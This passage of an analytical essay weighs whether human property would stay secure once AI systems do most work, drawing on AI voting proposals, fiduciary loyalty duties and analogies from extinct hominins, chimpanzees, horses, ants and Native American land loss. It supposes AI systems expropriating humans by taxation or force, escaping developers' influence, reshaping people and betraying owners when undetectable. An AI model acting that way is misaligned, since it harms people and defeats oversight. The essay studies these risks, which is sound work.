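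Inspection would not remove every reason for fear, however. A powerful AI might honestly follow a rule that owners forfeit their property once they become useless. It would pass any test of honesty but still be a danger to Assadi's A systems, which expect to become useless. AI systems could rob people without alarming each other only if they were confident that the rule applied only to humans and always would.

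Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice own most of the property and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. By law, the mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when this would collapse or what would replace it, but they are confident that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. They think a world in which people own most things and superintelligent machines do everything would be just as unstable.

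The story is convincing that the residents would soon run the city as they liked, because mice cannot check what anyone does in their name. It is weaker evidence that the mice would lose their property. Assadi's argument relies on one group's property becoming less secure when another group's is taken, and nothing in the story makes a resident's house less secure when the mice lose theirs. The mice also start out owning most of the city, which makes them a much more tempting target than a group that owns 1% of it.

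### Who keeps the records

The ice-cream seller is safe from Amazon partly because both are subject to a state that is stronger than either. Kulveit observes that a property right is usually a row in a state's or company's database. The row matters because the state has a monopoly on violence, can find out who is breaking the rules, and is willing to enforce them independently. Anyone who assumes that property will be secure is therefore also making assumptions about who governs.

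AI systems may do much of the governing. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI agents can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. He expects them to make and enforce law as well as use it. A family's title to its house might then depend on an AI registrar, an AI judge and robot police, even if the written law still favoured the family.

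In the discussion of Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies*, one reader argued that the existing order could survive. If AI systems keep following their developers' written specifications, which require them to obey national law, an executive who wanted to seize power would need help from officials and business leaders. These people are rich under the present system and would have reasons to keep money and shares valuable. Another reader expected such executives to replace the old owners, as industrial capitalists once replaced the aristocracy. Either outcome could occur even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, and neither reader says much about people who own only a house or a pension.

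Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more confident that ordinary people would keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on research into oil states, claim that a government living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Goldstein and Salib point out that in the classic cases, in the Gulf, governments own the oil and need only a few citizens to extract it. A government that taxes privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Norway, which has both large oil revenues and elections, still responds to its voters. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if a single company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to expropriate it and share out the proceeds.

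Their reply depends heavily on who owns the AI, as they acknowledge. They distinguish between worlds where a government owns one dominant AGI, where a few companies compete, where many people own cheap and capable models, and where billions of AI agents own themselves. Assadi's proposal leads towards the last of these, in which the AIs are the taxpayers who could threaten to stop production. If the AIs could also vote, humans would be the minority, so the power of a majority to expropriate a rich minority would no longer reassure them.

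### Taxes that people could not pay

Such a majority could legally tax away people's property without abolishing anyone's title. In an online exchange, a sceptic imagined a society of 8 billion people with no useful work and 8 trillion AIs that did everything. The AIs could vote for taxes on land, or even on atoms, that no human could afford. His opponent replied that people could hold index funds or gold, which would rise in value as the economy grew. This would help only while the tax rate was below the rate of return. If people's holdings earned 5% a year and the state taxed them at 8% a year, the holdings would lose half their value in about 23 years.

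An AI that votes to seize human land has to worry that its own land could be seized next. Taxation also weakens that fear, because a land tax can apply to every owner equally and still force out only those whose land earns too little to pay it. Only an AI that expected to become unproductive would have a selfish reason to vote against the tax, so people would again depend on the support of Assadi's A systems.

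The sceptic compared people in this position to pensioners. Young people today could gain by passing a law to kill everyone who has retired and share out their savings. He gave three reasons why they don't: they hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise against the power that old people have accumulated. He thought only the difficulty of organising would protect people from AIs, and that much smarter beings would soon overcome it. Assadi tries to restore the first reason by suggesting that AIs might become obsolete or want to retire. The second reason would require AIs to care about people, and Assadi tries not to rely on that kind of goodwill.

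His opponent answered that a group doesn't always do what would benefit it, because others could later do the same to its members. He noted that humans even keep groups like the Amish around. He argued that secure property suits agents who are unsure how powerful they will be later, if they dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The Amish show that a small minority with an unusual way of life can keep its land, but they are a poor model for people who have nothing to offer, because they grow food that others buy and their neighbours regard them as fellow citizens.

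The sceptic wanted to know how strongly the AIs would have to dislike risk, and nobody in the exchange worked it out. He guessed that they might roughly follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing bets that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. That would help protect human property, because a strict follower of the rule never accepts a bet that could lose it everything, however small the chance. An AI indifferent to risk would be deterred from seizing that property only if the added chance of losing everything exceeded the human share of wealth.

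Goldstein and Salib take the danger from AI voters seriously. People cannot cheaply produce millions of children who vote as they do, but anyone with enough computing power could produce millions of AIs that did. Under a rule of one vote for each AI, whoever bought the most compute would win the election. They suggest several remedies:

- denying the vote to AIs that merely carry out a particular person's wishes, since these would duplicate that person's vote
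- capping the total share of votes that AIs can cast
- limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, or requiring random variation in the political views of new ones

They would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. But a large enough majority can amend a constitution, as Assadi's Alaskan example shows. A cap on AI votes would have to apply to amendments too, and it would still work only if AI judges and police accepted the result.

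### A loyal AI for every owner

People might cope better with such an economy if each held property through an AI agent with a legal duty of loyalty, like a trustee's. The agent could assess firms its owner could not understand, easing the problem Millidge foresees for human investors. It could contest an unfair tax assessment within seconds, or examine a proposed treaty bot and notice the swindle that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to miss. If billions of such agents managed human property, a rule that only AIs may own things would become harder to apply, because many AIs would have a duty to resist it.

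*AI agent agency* examines whether the legal model of principal and agent fits AI. Under that model, a principal usually asks an agent to act for them, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, obedience, care and candour. It is unclear what it would mean for software to consent, and an owner's right to control an agent far more intelligent than they are might have no practical effect.

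The duty could instead fall on the companies behind the agent. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* recommends requiring developers and deployers to act in their users' best interests, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. This would address a problem that could arise long before superintelligence, since a company could build an agent that steers its users' savings towards the company's own products. The change would require action by technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress, and the precedent is not encouraging. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* recounts that Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed similar duties for digital platforms more than a decade ago, and that the idea influenced scholars but never took hold in law.

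Somebody would also have to establish that an agent was loyal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that current systems are not ready for the role because of problems of loyalty, trust and accountability. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) offers a framework for testing loyalty through observable behaviour. Such tests can catch an agent that favours the wrong party in a negotiation today, but they can't easily show what it would do once its owner could neither detect nor punish a betrayal.

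The proposal requires only that the owners' agents be loyal and about as capable as other AI systems, which could be indifferent to people. But a developer who could build a reliably loyal agent for everyone could probably build reliably loyal judges and tax officials too, and people would then be in much less danger to begin with. Filan makes a similar point about Assadi's hope that AI systems with a right to wages would voluntarily pay their developers back. A company that can train an AI to hand over its wages can probably train it to do most other things. Assadi answers that the values of later generations of AI may drift and that property rights would protect people if they did, but such drift would also threaten the loyalty of the owners' agents.

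Finally, a duty of loyalty needs a court to enforce it. Today an owner could sue a developer that had assets to lose, before a human judge. In an economy run by AI, the developer might have no human shareholders and the judge might be another AI. And if voters raised taxes until an owner could no longer afford their home, even a perfectly loyal agent could do little more than argue the owner's case and help them find cheaper housing.

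### What the law allows now

AI systems cannot currently own property in their own names. Kolt notes that they lack legal personhood, the status that lets a person or company hold rights and owe duties. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would therefore require a change in the law. Recent American legislation addresses harmful AI without granting such rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

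Software can nevertheless control money. Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payment. It would keep running even if the record of who owned it disappeared. Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's 2014 argument that banks could let anyone who knew an account's passcode make payments from it, without attaching the account to a named person or company.

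Fagan treats an unowned AI system as property. He argues that the creator should generally own it if it can be traced to them. Otherwise, it should usually go to the first party that gains access and takes custody, with a government bounty if the effort would not be worthwhile without one. His main concern is tax, because unowned AI could avoid it and undercut competitors that pay. The effect on the AI would be the opposite of what Assadi recommends, because an AI that had accumulated savings would have no legal right to keep them, and so no stake in protecting anyone else's property.

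## The record of other species

People have taken much of the land that animals lived on and the food that grew there, though animals never had legal title to either. Pessimists about AI usually cite *Homo erectus* and chimpanzees. Economists argue about horses, and ants come up when someone suggests that AI might trade with people. The evidence behind these comparisons varies widely in quality and is weakest for *Homo erectus*.

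### Homo erectus

*Homo erectus* survived for nearly two million years, about six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Kira Westaway, a geochronologist interviewed by Lee (2026) in *Scientists Thought Rainforests Doomed Homo Erectus. They Were Wrong*, says it was also the first human species to use fire and to leave Africa. It made stone hand axes. In 2015, Josephine Joordens and colleagues described a mussel shell from Trinil in Java that was engraved with a zigzag at least 430,000 years ago, and they attributed the engraving to *Homo erectus*. Its social life is mostly guesswork. Toolmaking may have involved some teaching and a little division of labour, but there is no sign of anything like property.

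The youngest firmly dated *Homo erectus* remains come from Ngandong, on the Solo River in central Java, where excavators found twelve skullcaps and two shin bones in the early 1930s. *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java, 117,000–108,000 years ago* (Rizal, Westaway and Zaim, 2019) dates the bone bed partly from the animal fossils in it. A news summary of that work by Southeast Asian Archaeology (2019) puts the arrival of modern humans in the region at around 70,000 years ago, and *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about 60,000. On these dates, modern humans reached Java roughly 40,000 to 50,000 years after *Homo erectus* had disappeared from it.

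Older measurements had suggested that *Homo erectus* overlapped with modern humans. *The Age of the 20 Meter Solo River Terrace, Java, Indonesia* recounts that animal teeth from the area once gave ages as low as 35,000 to 50,000 years. Some overlap is still possible, because the youngest known fossil is unlikely to come from the last animal that lived. "We can't say we dated the extinction," Russell Ciochon, one of the leaders of the Ngandong study, said in a statement reposted by Architexturez. But anyone who blames modern humans for the extinction has to assume that a population survived for tens of thousands of years without leaving any bones that researchers have found.

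Raia and colleagues investigated climate instead, matching the sites of six human species to a reconstruction of past temperature, rainfall and plant growth. They divided each species' history into periods and measured how much the climates it lived in during each period overlapped with all the climates it ever occupied. The overlap stayed fairly steady for most of each species' existence. In the last period it dropped sharply for *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals, the three whose lines ended in extinction. Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, reports that *Homo erectus* lost more than half of its climatic niche. It died out during the last ice age, the coldest period it had ever faced, and its final sites were in the warmest and wettest places then available to it.

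This is reasonable but thin evidence that the climate contributed to the extinction. The main analysis had only 61 records of *Homo erectus*, compared with 1,361 of Neanderthals. Its last period also covers about 100,000 years, too long to connect the extinction with any particular change in climate.

Two papers published in *Nature* in November 2026 cast doubt on another climatic explanation. They reported eight *Homo erectus* teeth from caves in southern China, between 324,000 and 184,000 years old, whose owners had lived in dense rainforest. Many researchers had thought that *Homo erectus* needed open country and could not cope when rainforest spread over its last refuge. *A multi-proxy approach to exploring Homo sapiens' arrival, environments and adaptations* describes a similar theory about archaic humans across Asia. Westaway, who worked on both *Nature* papers, told Lee that researchers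 should look elsewhere for the cause of the extinction.

Not everyone accepts that the teeth belonged to *Homo erectus*. In National Geographic's *Homo Erectus May Have Survived in China 200,000 Years Longer* (2026), Richard Potts of the Smithsonian Institution says the identification "looks really solid". But Hawks (2026) suspects in *Another rethink of Homo erectus and Denisovans with ancient proteins* that the teeth might have come from Denisovans, another extinct human group in Asia, because the papers compared them with only one possible Denisovan tooth.

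Denisovans also matter because they could have been rivals of *Homo erectus*. Nature Asia's *Ancient teeth hint at interactions between archaic humans* (2026) describes protein evidence, from six teeth about 400,000 years old, that the two may have coexisted and interacted in parts of East Asia. Raia and colleagues had written in 2020 that *Homo erectus* did not live alongside other human species. Nobody has shown that Denisovans drove *Homo erectus* out or that they were more intelligent.

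The record therefore does not show that a smarter rival displaced *Homo erectus*, and experts still do not know why it died out. Some researchers regard early African fossils as a regional form of *Homo erectus*, and that population may have evolved into later humans, including us, rather than dying out.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a better test because they certainly met modern humans. Modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared from the continent between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Neanderthals were capable. Popular Archaeology's *Climate change likely drove early human species to extinction, modeling study suggests* mentions their fitted clothes and glued spear points, and their cultural and genetic exchange with *Homo sapiens*.

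Raia and colleagues find that climate also played a part in the Neanderthals' extinction, but a smaller one. Neanderthals lost about a quarter of their climatic niche, and their last surroundings were not unusual for them. To separate climate from competition, the study estimated their vulnerability to the final change in climate from the conditions they had preferred in earlier periods. Neanderthals were more vulnerable than *Homo sapiens* in these estimates, even when the earlier periods predated the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Raia and colleagues conclude that climate change put Neanderthals at risk and that competition probably made things worse. They treat interbreeding as a possible complication, but note that other species probably contributed less than 2% of the genes of people today, which suggests that the groups remained largely separate.

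Axel Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, puts much more weight on competition. His computer model simulated Neanderthals and modern humans as they spread, interbred and competed for food in a changing climate. Abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not account for the extinction as a whole. The model reproduced the extinction realistically only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

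The two studies are hard to reconcile because neither observes competition directly. Raia and colleagues measure climate and infer a role for competition from the overlap in dates, while Timmermann's conclusion depends on how his model represents competition for food. Both studies allow that competition may have played a role, but no one can make even that claim about *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

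Competition can eliminate a population even without a large difference in ability. As an illustration that comes from neither study, suppose that the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans fell by 2% each generation. After 200 generations, or 5,000 years at 25 years per generation, the ratio would be less than 2% of its starting value. A Neanderthal might have noticed nothing unusual in a lifetime. This supports the pessimist's idea that slow competition for the same resources is enough, without war or a plan of extermination. But Neanderthals and modern humans ate much the same food, whereas AI systems would compete with people mainly for land, energy and materials.

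### Chimpanzees and other wild mammals

People have taken much of the chimpanzees' land. Estimates from the 2010s for the four subspecies add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals. Chimpanzees have disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso, Togo and the Gambia.

The western subspecies has declined especially badly. Chimpanzees build nests to sleep in, so researchers can estimate their numbers by walking set routes and counting nests. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared counts from two different years at each of 20 sites. They estimate that the population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, or about 6% a year. Its range shrank by only 20%, from 657,600 to 524,100 square kilometres. If both figures are right, the remaining range had about a quarter as many chimpanzees per square kilometre as before, so most of the loss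 happened on land where chimpanzees still live.

Kühl and colleagues blame farming, mining and other extraction, new roads, disease, poverty, civil conflict and weak law enforcement, but don't work out how much each contributed. Farmers clear forest, and hunters kill chimpanzees for meat. *Threat of mining to African great apes* (Junker and colleagues, 2024) estimates that mining could affect up to 180,000 great apes, around a third of Africa's total. Even well-meaning visitors do harm. Sophie Köndgen and colleagues (2008) traced fatal outbreaks of respiratory disease among chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire to human viruses, although they also found that the presence of researchers kept poachers away. Hardly any of these people want chimpanzees to die out; the miners, for example, are there for the ore under the chimpanzees' habitat.

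Chimpanzees do get some protection. An international treaty bans commercial trade in wild chimpanzees, and national parks shelter some of them. The American government stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015 and helps pay for a sanctuary for retired laboratory chimpanzees. People provide this protection because they find chimpanzees interesting, feel some kinship with them, or think harming them is wrong. The chimpanzees did not bargain for any of it, so they depend on goodwill. People have shown much less goodwill toward the forests in West Africa than toward the few hundred retired animals in the United States.

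*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) gives a rough idea of how much room people have left for other mammals.

| Group | Total weight, in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |
| Domestic dogs | about 20 |

Wild land mammals together weigh about a twentieth as much as people, and no more than pet and stray dogs. Animals that people find useful have multiplied, but farmers own them and decide how they live and when they die. Being useful to a stronger species may keep an animal fed without giving it any control over land.

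Optimists can answer that people ignore most species. Nobody has set out to exterminate plankton, and swimmers who meet jellyfish generally move away. On this view, a superintelligence would probably have better things to do than bother people. The comparison works only if AI systems have little use for what people need. Plankton live where nobody wants to build, but people occupy land that could hold solar panels or data centres. That makes their position more like that of forest animals, whose land farmers can plough, at least once AI systems have used up the sites where nobody lives.

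### Horses

Horses worked in the human economy for centuries and then lost nearly all their jobs, which makes them the closest animal parallel to workers facing automation. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses in 1966. His warning lost favor when mass unemployment did not follow, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* argues that the comparison is worth reconsidering, partly because horses kept their jobs through many earlier inventions.

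A horse towing a canal barge can pull about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. Overall demand for horses still held up after canals were built, contrary to some people's expectations, because cheaper transport led to far more goods being moved. Railways did eliminate some of the work horses did. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were needed to carry rail passengers and freight onward from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

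The internal combustion engine then replaced most horses. The American horse population peaked in the 1910s at a little over 20 million. It had fallen 70% by 1950 and 85%, to around 3 million, by 1960. The change took decades because early tractors were poor at many jobs. In 1915, a tractor maker assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light work. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules.

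Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, argue that farmers switched to tractors much faster than this long overlap suggests. Many farmers who bought tractors kept their horses, partly out of affection. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Much of the decline probably came from farmers not breeding replacements for animals that grew old. An economy can therefore keep employing its existing workers for years after it stops needing new ones.

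Comparative advantage did not save horses, because they cost money to keep. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or move five tons a mile, while a tractor can plough five acres or move fifty tons a mile. Using the horse to plough an acre frees the tractor to move ten more tons. If moving those ten tons earns less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

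Keeping a horse became unprofitable even though tractors made fodder cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the discussion of the essay, its author suggests that the other costs of a horse, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time, did not fall in the same way. Horses also became less useful as towns rebuilt their roads for cars. Similarly, machines might make food cheap while housing became more expensive, and a workplace designed for AI might make people less productive.

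Tabarrok, who expects people to fare better than horses, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, being about 100 times as good at everything horses did. This is doubtful, and engines did not need an equal advantage in every task to replace horses. The tractor in the ploughing example has a bigger advantage in haulage than in ploughing, and the horse still loses its job. Real horses could also find their own way home, feed themselves on grass and produce more horses. Engines replaced them anyway, because factories could make more engines wherever these were even slightly cheaper. AI systems would be even easier to multiply.

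His other reasons are better. Unlike horses, people can learn to use new technology, as farm workers did when they learned to drive tractors. People also own property. A horse's earnings went to its owner, who spent them on things that horses could not make, but a person who owns shares in an AI company can receive part of its earnings even if AI replaces their own work. Workers can also vote for taxes on machines, and they are customers themselves. While people have these advantages, a fall in the value of their work need not reduce their numbers or their comfort. None of the advantages comes from working, though, so they would protect people only if people kept their property and votes after losing their jobs.

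People might also keep some jobs because other people enjoy their company. Horses are a somewhat encouraging precedent. The American Horse Council put the number of horses in the United States at between six and seven million in 2023, roughly twice as many as in 1960, even though hardly any now plough or haul freight. Racing and riding lessons require actual horses. But owners decide how many horses to breed and how much pasture they get, and numbers recovered because people grew rich enough to keep horses for pleasure.

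### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing worth buying, and that people could take anything they did have. Grace (2023) disputes this in *We don't trade with ants*, and argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects away from crops or carrying glue to a crack that nobody can reach. People cannot get these services by force, because killing the ants would leave none to do the work.

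Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and supposes they might want $5 to give up foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip an animal carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, it moves about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so both sides could gain if people paid ants to clean. This trade doesn't happen because people cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. An ant might not be able to remember a deal for five minutes. People would gain even from a much simpler bargain, in which the ants left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden.

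AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. Grace also accepts that the comparison is too favorable to people in one respect, because ants can do things that people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks people might still have many small uses when AI first becomes very powerful, because it may not yet be able to do everything they can.

Critics reply that the ability to communicate does not by itself make trade worth its cost. Talking ants would also have to keep their promises and do a useful job reliably. Most importantly, they would have to do it at least as cheaply as any machine, since a cafeteria owner with a cleaning robot that costs $2 a day would not pay a colony $5. Horses understood their drivers well enough to plough a straight furrow, but machines with no such understanding still replaced them.

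Dealing with a weaker party can also bring risks. Suppose an ant colony's cleaning is worth $20 a day and leaves a profit of $15 after wages. If there is a 1% chance each day that resentful ants will chew through wiring worth $2,000, the expected damage of $20 a day exceeds the profit, and the owner is better off without them. People might take offence at the terms an AI offered, and a few might try to sabotage it. An AI that expected this would have less reason to deal with any of them, unless it could tell which ones were reliable.

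Even when people can communicate with animals, they seldom bargain with them. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the most obedient animals over many generations. A dog gets food and affection for good behaviour, but it cannot leave for an owner who offers more. An AI with enough power over people might similarly prefer to change them, or to breed more agreeable ones, instead of meeting their terms.

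Monkeys in Bali are one exception. They steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks, which works because they have something the tourists want and chasing them is too much trouble. The same would apply to people who could make themselves troublesome to remove, as in Henry Thompson's game where owners can punish theft. However, the stronger side could avoid giving anything by making a clear threat. If ants believed that a householder would poison them, they would leave without being given any honey.

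Grace is right that the saying about ants gives the wrong reason why people don't trade with them. Her argument also gives some reason to expect AI to trade with people while they can still do certain things more cheaply than it can. Once they no longer can, being able to talk with AI would help people only if they had something else to offer or withhold.

### What makes people different from these animals

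In the better-attested cases, the more capable species did not treat arrangements that existed before it arrived as binding. Chimpanzees defend territories against other chimpanzees, but logging companies have not recognised those territories as claims to the land. This supports the pessimist's case because it counts against the assumption that a more intelligent newcomer will automatically join existing institutions.

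Yet no other species has made its own rival, as people are doing with AI. Chimpanzees had no influence over how human minds developed, whereas developers choose what AI systems learn from and which behaviour to reward. For now, people are more like dog breeders than wolves. Developers' methods are imperfect, and AI systems could escape human influence or take over the design of their successors. Still, the fate of animals that could not shape their rivals is weak evidence about how well people will do alongside AI.

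People and AI systems can also use the same legal institutions. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognise a captive chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person with a right to liberty. One of its main reasons was that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally responsible for what they do. People can, and they can write contracts that AI systems can read. Chimpanzees could not make agreements with the farmers who cleared their forests. But a shared language and written agreements have not always protected the weaker side, since many peoples who signed treaties with their conquerors still lost their land.

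## The record of peoples who lost their land

Unlike chimpanzees, Native Americans traded with the settlers, signed treaties with them and argued cases before the US Supreme Court, but they still lost almost all their land. A barrier between species can't explain that loss, so their history is better evidence than any animal's about whether talk, trade and law protect a weaker party.

### How much land Native Americans lost

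In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), Farrell, Burow and colleagues assembled treaties, court records, tribal archives and maps for most of the Indigenous nations in what is now the contiguous United States. For each nation, they compared the earliest lands on record with the lands that federal or state governments recognise as tribal today.

| Measure | Result |
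|---|---|
| Area where at least one tribe was present | Fell 93.9%, from 7.0 million to 0.43 million square kilometres |
| Total of all tribes' areas, counting shared land once for each tribe | Fell 98.9% |
| Tribes with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
| Present land of the remaining tribes, compared with their historical land | 2.6% on average; the median is 0.4% |
| Distance between a tribe's old and new lands | 239 km on average; the median is 131 km |

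For the historical period, Farrell and colleagues count a tribe with territory anywhere in a county as present in the whole county, but their present-day figures are based on much smaller census blocks. This difference exaggerates the loss. Gaps in the historical record have the opposite effect, and the researchers think they have probably underestimated how much land tribes once had. Neither problem is big enough to change the overall finding.

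The new lands were worse in some ways. They get 23% less rain than the old ones, have about two more days a year above 100°F, and are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. But they are lower and flatter, which generally suits farming. The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that the weaker party ends up on land nobody else can use.

Native peoples also lost land that settlers had initially passed over. The United States took the Black Hills from the Lakotas in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains cites this as a notable example of an agreement obtained by manipulation.

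### When buying was cheaper than fighting

The early United States usually bought land. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), explain that the new government had little money and no standing army, and feared invasion from Canada. Native fighters' bows were also more accurate than the guns of the time and quicker to reload. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land would cost less than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war fought for a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

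Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this reasoning into a general model. Each side compares what it would gain and lose by fighting with what it would gain and lose by negotiating. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, write the surplus from trade as

*S* = *CF* − *GF* − *CT*

where *CF* is the cost of fighting, *GF* the gain from fighting and *CT* the cost of trading. Trade makes sense when *S* is positive for the two sides taken together.

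Even then, people may fight if somebody else pays for the war. Suppose 100 settler families want a valley worth $100 to each of them, its owners would sell it for $5,000, and a war to take it would cost $30,000. If the families have to pay for the war, each spends $300 to gain $100, so they buy the valley for $50 each instead. But if a million households share the cost of the war through taxes, each pays three cents. The settlers then have a strong reason to lobby for war, and few taxpayers have enough at stake to oppose them.

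A standing army was one cause of this change. Shawn Regan, in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, gives another from Anderson and McChesney's account. Eastern tribes were mostly farmers with land rights that their neighbours recognised, so a buyer knew whom to pay. Tribes on the Great Plains followed bison herds and found it harder to enforce claims to particular places, which made negotiation more expensive.

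Anderson and McChesney's main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. According to the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and became much more common after the army grew during the Civil War. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Regan stresses its growth after the Civil War. The pattern fits the model with either date, but other things changed at the same time, including the number of settlers and their weapons.

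The count also has two weaknesses. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, so treaties would have stopped then whatever the cost of fighting. And a treaty does not prove that the bargain was peaceful. *Settler colonialism, coercion and activism* (2020), which presents a rival economic model, counts coercion short of war as a form of violence. On that view, the early decades were less peaceful than the number of battles suggests.

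Candela and Geloso test the idea in a place where no state would pay for a war. French colonists known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now Canada, for more than a century. France and Britain took little interest in governing the Acadians. The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq both made decisions by consensus, so no small group could make the others fight for its benefit. The two peoples remained at peace until 1755, when British forces deported most of the Acadians. But the Acadians farmed mainly tidal marshes that they had drained themselves, so they may have had little reason to fight the Mi'kmaq for land in any case.

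If the model is right, people should worry about who pays for force as well as about AI making it cheap. A company that had to hire its own robot army to clear a town might prefer to buy the houses. It might choose force instead if the police would clear the town at public expense.

### Treaties grew harsher as American power grew

The political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaty terms changed in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). He collected about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to compare their wording and place them on a scale from conciliatory to harsh. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" were typical of conciliatory treaties, and "relinquish" and "reservation" were typical of harsh ones.

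Spirling found that the terms of US agreements with tribes worsened in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Terms changed little in 1871, when the president lost the power to make treaties with tribes, though historians often treat that year as the turning point. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, particular institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker side.

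That conclusion is somewhat broader than the evidence. The 1871 reform changed which American officials dealt with the tribes but gave the tribes no new way to enforce an agreement, so Spirling's results don't show whether a stronger protection, such as votes in Congress, would have helped. An agreement's wording is also an imperfect measure of what a tribe received. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) studied prices instead and reached a compatible result, finding that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

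Carlos and colleagues examined when tribes ceded land in 1,855 present-day counties. Tribes were more likely to cede land in a county if settlers had moved into a neighbouring one, even at low densities. Tribes had ceded at least some land in half of these counties by the end of the 1820s, though the counties averaged only about two settlers per square mile at the start of that decade.

In an ordinary market, this growing demand would have made the owners rich, but tribes gained much less because the law allowed them only one buyer. A British proclamation of 1763 gave the Crown the sole right to buy Indigenous land, and Congress gave the federal government a similar right in 1790. The rule reduced disputes over private purchases, but it also meant no rival could offer a better price, and the one permitted buyer could threaten to send soldiers.

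Limits on who may buy land therefore need careful design. Korinek and Stiglitz's proposed ban on selling land to AI systems would lower the price human owners could get. The ban would still protect them if they could safely refuse to sell, which many tribes could not.

### Contracts between unequal parties

Most Native land changed hands through documents that looked like ordinary contracts. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner argues that the transactions ranged from free exchange to outright theft, with no clear line between them, and that neither conquest nor consent describes the process well. Carlos and colleagues adopt his view of the transactions. As settlers became more powerful, they gained control of the institutions that decided which sales were valid.

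United States law on Native land changed in small steps. In 1810 the Supreme Court allowed Georgia to sell future rights to land that its Native owners had not yet given up. In 1823 the Court held that tribes could occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. Congress gave squatters on public land the right to buy it at the minimum price, at first for two years at a time and then permanently in 1841. In 1862 it promised the Union Pacific railway land along a route that crossed territory tribes still owned, and promised to end the tribes' title as quickly as possible.

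Even a signed agreement could fail to protect a people's land. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed treaties to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators argued that the reservations contained minerals, and that the whole American army could not keep miners out once digging there became profitable.

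The historian Eric Foner (2006), reviewing Banner's book in the London Review of Books, disputes its emphasis on contracts. He writes that whites wanted Native land from the outset and eventually got almost all of it, crushing resistance with violence. The two accounts are compatible if the threat of violence explains why so many tribes signed contracts.

These sales make it hard to distinguish being outbid from being expropriated. A tribe that sold some hunting grounds for a price it liked was outbid, and one that signed with soldiers nearby was expropriated, but both left similar deeds. Similarly, an owner might sell land to an AI system willingly, or because a court had narrowed their rights and they expected to lose the land anyway. A record showing that AI systems had paid for everything they held would not establish which had happened.
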